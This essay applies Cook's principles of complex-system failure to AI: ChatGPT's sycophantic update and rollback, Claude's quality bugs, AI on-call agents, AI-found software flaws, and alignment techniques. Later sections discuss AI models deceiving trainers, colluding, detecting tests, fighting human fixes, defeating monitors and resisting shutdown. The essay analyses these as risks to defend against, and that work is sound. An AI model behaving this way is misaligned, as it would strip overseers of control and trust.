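Calling the launch a gamble (point 10) adds little without considering the stakes. Suppose launching with a serious flaw does five times as much harm as a delay long enough to find and fix it. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above one in five. A company can also reduce the stakes by releasing an update to a few volunteers first.

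### The rollback and the fixes (points 5, 14 and 15)

The thumbs signal illustrates point 14, on new kinds of failure. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so training on it should remove many ordinary mistakes. But it also made a larger failure possible, which became apparent in only about two days because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

However, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding, so OpenAI knowingly ran ChatGPT in degraded mode (point 5). Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern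 that lasted through the spring and summer.

Anthropic's Claude ran in degraded mode that summer without the company realizing it. Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), describes three overlapping bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but the share rose to a peak of 16 percent after Anthropic changed how it spread work among its servers. The other two put odd characters into answers and made Claude choose worse responses, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports. Claude kept working, as Cook would predict, but he credits this partly to people who work around known faults, and Anthropic's staff did not yet know about these. OpenAI recognized a fault that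 reached everyone within days, whereas Anthropic's first bug, which affected few requests at first, lasted about a month.

After the April incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

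The sycophancy test is the kind of remedy Cook criticizes in point 15, one aimed only at the last step before an accident. But his reason, that the identical accident was unlikely to recur anyway, looks wrong here. Training on users' approval keeps recreating the pressure to flatter, and two successive updates had already turned out sycophantic, so a test for this one fault is worth having. The new rule on blocking launches is a more fundamental change because it alters what counts as a reason to stop one.

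The fixes could cause new problems. Developers might train a model until it passes the sycophancy test, only for it to flatter people in long conversations that the test doesn't cover. A model can also become too cold. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and better at recognizing mental health problems, but some users felt they had lost a friend. This doesn't show that the new tests caused the coldness. The pressure Cook describes in point 9 also outlasted the fixes. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

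### Judging the testers' warning afterward (point 8)

OpenAI now says that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. Anyone assessing that claim has to allow for the effect of knowing the outcome, which can be large even among experts. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone badly. Some patients had temporary injuries and others permanent ones. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random into two sets, and the reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

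The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they made the reverse change. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

This is outcome bias, in which a bad result makes the decision look worse. Hindsight bias makes the result seem more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by telling people the odds. Their 20 students read about a physician who chose a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 0.85 on average if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. The anesthesiologists had no such figure, so both biases may have affected their ratings. Cook's point 8 is about hindsight bias, and he describes outcome bias in point 10 when he complains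 that people judge gambles by their results.

The effect is not always so large. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents with varying outcomes. On a five-point scale, average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Participants also recommended punitive measures more often after a death, 67 times compared with 42. But they thought the incidents were about equally avoidable whatever the outcome, which would be unexpected if hindsight bias were strong. Experts in patient safety were less biased than others but still showed some bias. Cook's claim that hindsight bias is the primary obstacle to investigating accidents is stronger than these results support.

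For OpenAI, the question about hindsight is how clear the warning was before the launch. In its May account, the company says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. On the day that account appeared, the technology site VentureBeat published Franzen's *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (2025), a headline that could easily lead readers to imagine a plain warning about flattery. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. They spoke after the event, so hindsight could have affected their memories too. The channel's messages from before April 24 would be much better evidence.

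Outcome bias raises the separate question of whether the launch was a bad decision given what OpenAI knew. The answer depends on how often testers are uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the flawed ones. If they also feel uneasy about 40 percent of the sound ones, an update that makes them uneasy has only an 18 percent chance of being flawed. If they feel uneasy about just 5 percent of the sound ones, the chance is 64 percent. With the one-in-five threshold from the earlier example, OpenAI should launch in the first case and wait in the second. The company has not said in either account how often its testers had raised false alarms.

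Outsiders may still give the outcome some weight. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it lacks information the decision maker had. One can also criticize the missing sycophancy test without hindsight, because OpenAI had already told its models not to flatter people and a competitor had shown how to check for flattery.

### Root causes and responsibility (point 7)

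On April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which sounds like a root cause. In its second account, on May 2, it described several training changes, a missing test, A/B measures that could not detect the problem, and a mistaken decision to launch.

Cook would prefer the second explanation. In his view, if every fault was necessary and none was sufficient, nobody can isolate a root cause. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker draws the same conclusion from the same premise in *The Field Guide* (2017).

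The conclusion follows if a root cause has to be sufficient by itself. But an investigator may use the term for the factor most worth fixing, and Cook's premise doesn't rule that out. If several factors were all necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so it makes sense to start with the one that is easiest to fix. A sycophancy test is much easier to add than a new way of learning from users. Some factors also matter more because they contribute to many accidents. Training on users' approval could push every future model toward flattery, whereas a misjudgment at one launch may never recur.

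Cook's defenders can accept this ranking and still object to the label, because people who think they have found the root cause tend to stop looking. Leveson calls this "root cause seduction" in her MIT OpenCourseWare notes, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*. She warns that organizations that fix only symptoms have "the same accident over and over". The two consecutive flattering updates fit her view better than Cook's.

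Another objection is that if the reward signals, the tests and the company's goals all contributed, it may seem that nobody has to answer for the launch. This is a real danger, but naming a single cause doesn't remove it. The company's April explanation blamed one technical mistake, and a user complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that there was "no accountability" in it. Blaming an individual can protect an organization too. Reason (1997) observed that familiar responses such as "blame and train" relieve anxiety because the organization is seen to be doing something, even if those responses do not make it safer.

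With CAST, Leveson's method of accident analysis, investigators can assign work to particular people without naming a root cause. They first identify the hazard and the safety rule that the system failed to enforce. Then they map everyone who was supposed to control the hazard, from the operator up to the regulator. For each person or organization, they ask what they were responsible for, what they did, what they believed, and why their actions made sense to them at the time. Finally, they recommend changes, make someone responsible for each one, and check later whether it worked.

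Her notes apply the method to Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short for it. US accident investigators named the crew's failure to check their position as the probable cause, though they also faulted the aviation regulator. The CAST analysis, by a Comair pilot, found many more problems. Construction had changed the route to the runway, but the crew's chart did not show this, and the airline had not passed on the airport's notice about it. A single tired controller was doing two jobs. The regulator required improved taxiway markings at only 15 percent of airports with airline service. Each finding suggests a repair that a particular organization could make.

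*Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, Joel Parker Henderson's summary of Leveson's handbook, says that investigators using CAST have to set priorities and budgets for their recommendations, which also answers the objection about cost. CAST does not determine who deserves punishment, because Leveson leaves blame to the courts and has investigators start by assuming that people were trying to do a good job. A separate inquiry has to establish whether someone knowingly hid a danger.

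By Leveson's standard, OpenAI's May account is a good start. It describes what the company knew and why launching seemed reasonable, and it lists repairs at several levels. But OpenAI named nobody to be responsible for the repairs, set no deadlines, and did not say how it would check whether they worked. It also investigated itself, whereas Henderson's summary advises using a team independent of the managers in charge when the accident happened.

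## AI agents as operators, AI attackers, and catastrophes that allow no second try

Cook described systems that people operate, whose flaws combine by chance, and whose failures leave survivors who can learn from them. AI could change each of these conditions.

### AI agents that answer the alarm (points 12, 14 and 17)

Companies that run online services keep engineers "on call" to investigate alarms at any hour. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes that AI agents answer these alarms first. An agent would close false alarms and record why, and investigate real ones by testing several explanations at once. If it found the cause, it would write a repair for an engineer to approve, and it would wake someone only if it got stuck.

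Tane, who is building a company on this idea, argues that engineers set alarms to suit their own limited attention, ignoring small changes because it isn't worth waking someone for each one. An agent could check thousands of weak signals, such as a 3 percent rise in the slowest response times, before they turn into an outage.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects such agents to repair many faults, but worries about the rare complicated one that they make worse and keep trying to fix. By the time people stepped in, they would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done. They might even have to fight agents that were still making changes.

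Hochstein starts from Ashby's law, under which a control system must be more complex the more states it has to handle. He concludes that an agent able to deal with most outages will be hard for people to predict. He points to the crashes of Air France 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in which control systems behaved in ways the crews did not expect. He also cites a talk in which OpenAI described agents whose surprising behavior led to security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company.

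Neither writer mentions Cook, and they disagree less than they seem to. Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can act without permission. Tane wants an engineer to approve or reject each repair, but he also wants engineers to sleep through the night, and someone would have to wake up to approve a repair at 3 a.m. Teams that adopt his plan will therefore be tempted to let the agents act alone.

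Whether to use AI agents as operators depends on more than the average result. Suppose agents shorten each of 200 faults a year by half an hour, which saves 100 hours of disruption. Once every two years, they also turn a two-hour outage into a two-day one, which adds an average of 23 hours a year. Total disruption still falls by an average of 77 hours a year, but a hospital that can manage without its records for half an hour may not manage for two days. Cook warns in point 14 that changes meant to reduce frequent, minor failures can create rare, severe ones.

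Tane suggests that teams begin with a two-week trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates the team's noisiest alarm, and the engineers count how often they noticed something it missed. This is an easy and sensible way to test routine work. But a very complicated fault that occurs once a year has only about a 4 percent chance of occurring during those two weeks.

### Can agents do the adapting?

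Cook calls human practitioners "the adaptable element of complex systems". Anthropic's *Claude on call* suggests that they are no longer the only one. For several months, an agent running on Claude has been the first to respond when Anthropic's systems for testing and releasing code break. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It and a second agent make some version of all four adaptations that Cook lists in point 12.

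| Adaptation in point 12 | What Anthropic's agents do | Who takes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the exposure of vulnerable parts | Say when to take part of a computing cluster out of service | Engineers |
| Concentrate resources where demand will be high | Explain how to add capacity during a surge | Engineers |
| Keep a way to retreat | Release a change to a little of the traffic first, then raise or lower the share | An agent with an engineer's permissions |
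| Detect changes early | Read every relevant alarm and decide whether it can wait until morning | An agent |

Anthropic sells this product and concedes that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time", but it doesn't say how often the agent's first diagnosis is wrong. Mistakes also do little harm in this setting, because a broken test system mostly delays Anthropic's own engineers. Still, the account makes it hard to argue that only people can adapt a system from moment to moment. Whether agents can adapt to something new is a harder question, and we can't answer it from a record of mostly familiar faults.

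Teams can make Hochstein's scenario less likely by limiting agents to reversible actions, requiring them to stop and wake an engineer after one failed repair, and giving engineers a single switch that halts every agent. With these limits, repairs would be slower and engineers would get less sleep than Tane promises.

### What engineers learn on call (points 13 and 18)

On-call work also trains the people who do it. If an engineer handles 50 faults a year and agents take over 95 percent of them, only the two or three hardest are left. Beginners learn on the easy cases, which agents would take first, so a team would find it harder to train the new experts that Cook calls for in point 13.

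Antimetal's *ai for on call*, a page from a company that sells AI tools for on-call engineers, admits that engineers who never gather the evidence themselves may struggle when the assistant is unavailable or wrong. Its answer is to keep the raw evidence one click away from every summary. That helps engineers who already know how to read the evidence, but it doesn't give them or anyone else practice in gathering or interpreting it.

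Allspaw wrote in 2009 that point 18, on experience with failure, was his favorite, and that fear could be a strong motive for keeping a changing system safe. Engineers have less to fear if AI agents handle every outage while they sleep. Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, argues that even before AI agents, rented servers and free code libraries had let companies replace specialists with generalists, which reduced the influence of the people best placed to notice trouble.

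Agents can accumulate experience of their own. Anthropic's agent keeps a log of every incident the team has resolved and reads it before each new investigation. One entry corrects the engineer who built the agent, because he drew a conclusion from a settings file before looking at the measurements. But the agent also relies on a 617-line guide to one type of bug, which records the steps this engineer takes when he investigates and which he produced by working through a real incident with Claude. If engineers stop doing such investigations, it is unclear who will be able to write the next guide or judge one written by an agent.

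Companies could preserve some of this skill with drills. Software teams already break parts of their own systems on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering, and they could do it with the agents switched off. The drills would take time from other work and would cover only failures someone had thought of.

### Attackers who look for flaws that line up (points 3 and 4)

In Cook's account, flaws line up by bad luck, but an attacker looks for flaws that line up. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, commented in September 2026 that AI can find such flaws or create them.

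Suppose a system has three independent defenses, each of which misses one threat in 100. All three will miss the same threat in one case in a million (100 × 100 × 100). If they also share a weakness that disables all of them once in 1,000 cases, failure becomes about 1,000 times as likely. Even without that weakness, an attacker who makes a million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

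A clever attacker may need far fewer attempts. An attacker who can see which defense blocked an attempt, and can reuse whatever got past the earlier ones, can beat the defenses one at a time. Each takes about 100 attempts on average, so all three take about 300. Defenders therefore gain a lot by not revealing which layer stopped an attack and by locking out anyone who keeps trying.

Real software contains many old flaws. Breck-McKye reports that in October 2026, researchers using AI tools found a way to take over websites that run on PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of the world's sites. The bugs had been there for more than ten years and were latent failures of the kind Cook describes in point 4. His claim that people can rarely tell in advance which latent failures will matter was true until the researchers had a better way to look for them.

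Breck-McKye also describes an attack on widely used JavaScript packages in May 2026, and concludes that in such a system "a single error can compromise everything". His own account fits Cook's point 3 better, because the attacker needed three weaknesses: a badly configured test process, a store of shared code that the process trusted, and a package manager that let this code run scripts. Programmers had tolerated the last two for years.

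The search need not be malicious. The security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes people who tell an AI to hack a system from an AI that does so on its own, by following the system's rules in a way that defeats their purpose. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), he considers the second case worse because it may go unnoticed. In his example, a researcher was training a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backward because it had no sensors at the back.

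### What the vulnerability figures show

If AI were making aligned flaws much easier to exploit, attacks should have risen along with discoveries. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that public catalogs recorded more than twice as many security flaws by mid-November 2026 as in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which made the count, says researchers found most of them with AI's help. But *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4 percent.

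Even if the share stays the same, the number rises as the total grows. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 recorded flaws for 2025, and 1.4 percent of that is about 670. The same share of VulnCheck's figure for 2026, 100,222, is about 1,400.

Other counts show a smaller rise. Cisco's research unit Talos found that recorded flaws grew by 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws grew by 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the share of recorded flaws that were exploited fell by about a third. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about 67 percent (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

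The share is a poor measure in any case, because more organizations can now file records, which raises the number of recorded flaws for reasons unrelated to danger. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, keeps the two counts apart for this reason. All three counts still show that attackers are exploiting more flaws than before.

Finding flaws also helps defenders, who can then repair them. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping research more than attacks (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But a repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study published repairs and attack systems whose owners have not yet installed them. The outcome then depends on whether owners install a repair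 before attackers exploit the flaw, and a hospital with old equipment may be slow to do so.

These figures are only indirect evidence about Mollick's worry. They are counts of individual flaws that attackers used, whereas a catastrophe in Cook's sense requires several failures to combine. The number of exploited flaws could double in a year whether or not such a catastrophe occurred.

### Safety methods that share weaknesses

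Shared weaknesses are also a problem for the methods developers use to make AI models behave as intended. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. The paper starts from Reason's Swiss cheese model and does not cite Cook.

Two failure modes arise outside the model. Developers may be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, or AI may advance very far or very suddenly. AIs may also deceive people, either when a model pretends early in training to share its developers' goals or when several AIs collude. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, may make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Checking an answer may be as hard for people as producing it. Good behavior learned in training may carry over to new situations in dangerous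 ways.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, plus 1 unclear |
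| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, plus 2 unclear |

The weaknesses that techniques share matter more than the number each one has. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share all five weaknesses of human feedback, so adding them to human feedback closes none of those gaps. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, leaving one clear gap, the risk that training generalizes dangerously. Scientist AI looks best in theory, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models, which competing companies may not accept.

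The analysis rests on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. When two techniques share a failure mode, the same condition threatens both, but they won't necessarily fail together. Some entries in the table are debatable. For instance, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification there as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which they consider promising because such controls work differently.

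### Failures that nobody could learn from (points 3 and 18)

A commenter on Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 post raised the more basic objection that people developed the theory of complex systems for hazardous technologies that could not permanently disempower humanity. If a misaligned and very capable AI did that on its first serious failure, nobody could use the experience to improve the next AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

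Point 18 requires experience of the conditions in which a system starts to deteriorate, not of the worst outcome. People learned how to prevent accidental nuclear detonations without first causing one. The objection therefore succeeds only if smaller failures provide too little information about the largest one.

Near misses are one source of such lessons. Cook says in point 5 that reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier "proto-accidents" that almost became catastrophes. Near misses can help only if a dangerous AI causes smaller trouble first and people recognize it. Unlike a worn valve, an AI that aimed to escape human control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Cook's claim is also based on looking back from known accidents, so it doesn't show how often anyone would have understood the warning beforehand.

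Simulations let people watch a model fail without real harm, provided that it behaves the same way in a test as outside one. Schneier recounts how Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and run differently during it, and nobody caught them for years. A capable model might learn to recognize tests without anyone programming it to.

Developers can also release a model in stages, giving it more users and more powerful tools as they gain confidence. This approach relies on the danger growing gradually and on developers still being able to return to an earlier stage. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering ChatGPT update because the old version was available and the new one did nothing to prevent the switch. If capability jumped suddenly between two stages, the record from the earlier stage would be a much less useful guide to the later one.

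People can also learn from accidents with today's AI, if the same causes would produce a catastrophe. The ChatGPT update is a promising case because a model that learns to please its raters is a mild version of one that learns to deceive them. An outage that a repair agent caused by mistake would be less useful for studying deception, but it might show how quickly people can regain control.

Hendrycks and Woodside accept that an existential catastrophe would be the last thing anyone observed. They propose relying on conditions that have helped in other hazardous fields, such as a strong safety culture. This assumes that AI is similar enough to those fields. The commenter doubted that it is, because people built the systems in those fields with human intelligence in mind.

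Point 3, that catastrophe requires multiple failures, might not hold for AI, since a misaligned goal might be enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. The usual reply is that the AI would still have to get past access limits, monitoring and human approval. Point 3 then still holds, because each of those defenses has to fail too, but it is much less reassuring if the AI is trying to make them fail. Suppose four defenses fail independently of each other. If each fails one time in ten against ordinary faults, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a misaligned AI that is trying to defeat them has an even chance against each, it gets past all four once in 16.

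The reply therefore assumes that some defenses do not depend on the AI's cooperation and that the AI cannot defeat them. Keeping a computer off the network does not require the AI's cooperation, but a monitor running on a copy of the same model may share the AI's goals.

Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve so that developers could switch if models began to resist being shut down. This is good advice if the resistance is weak at first, but developers will have no chance to switch if nobody can stop the first model that resists.
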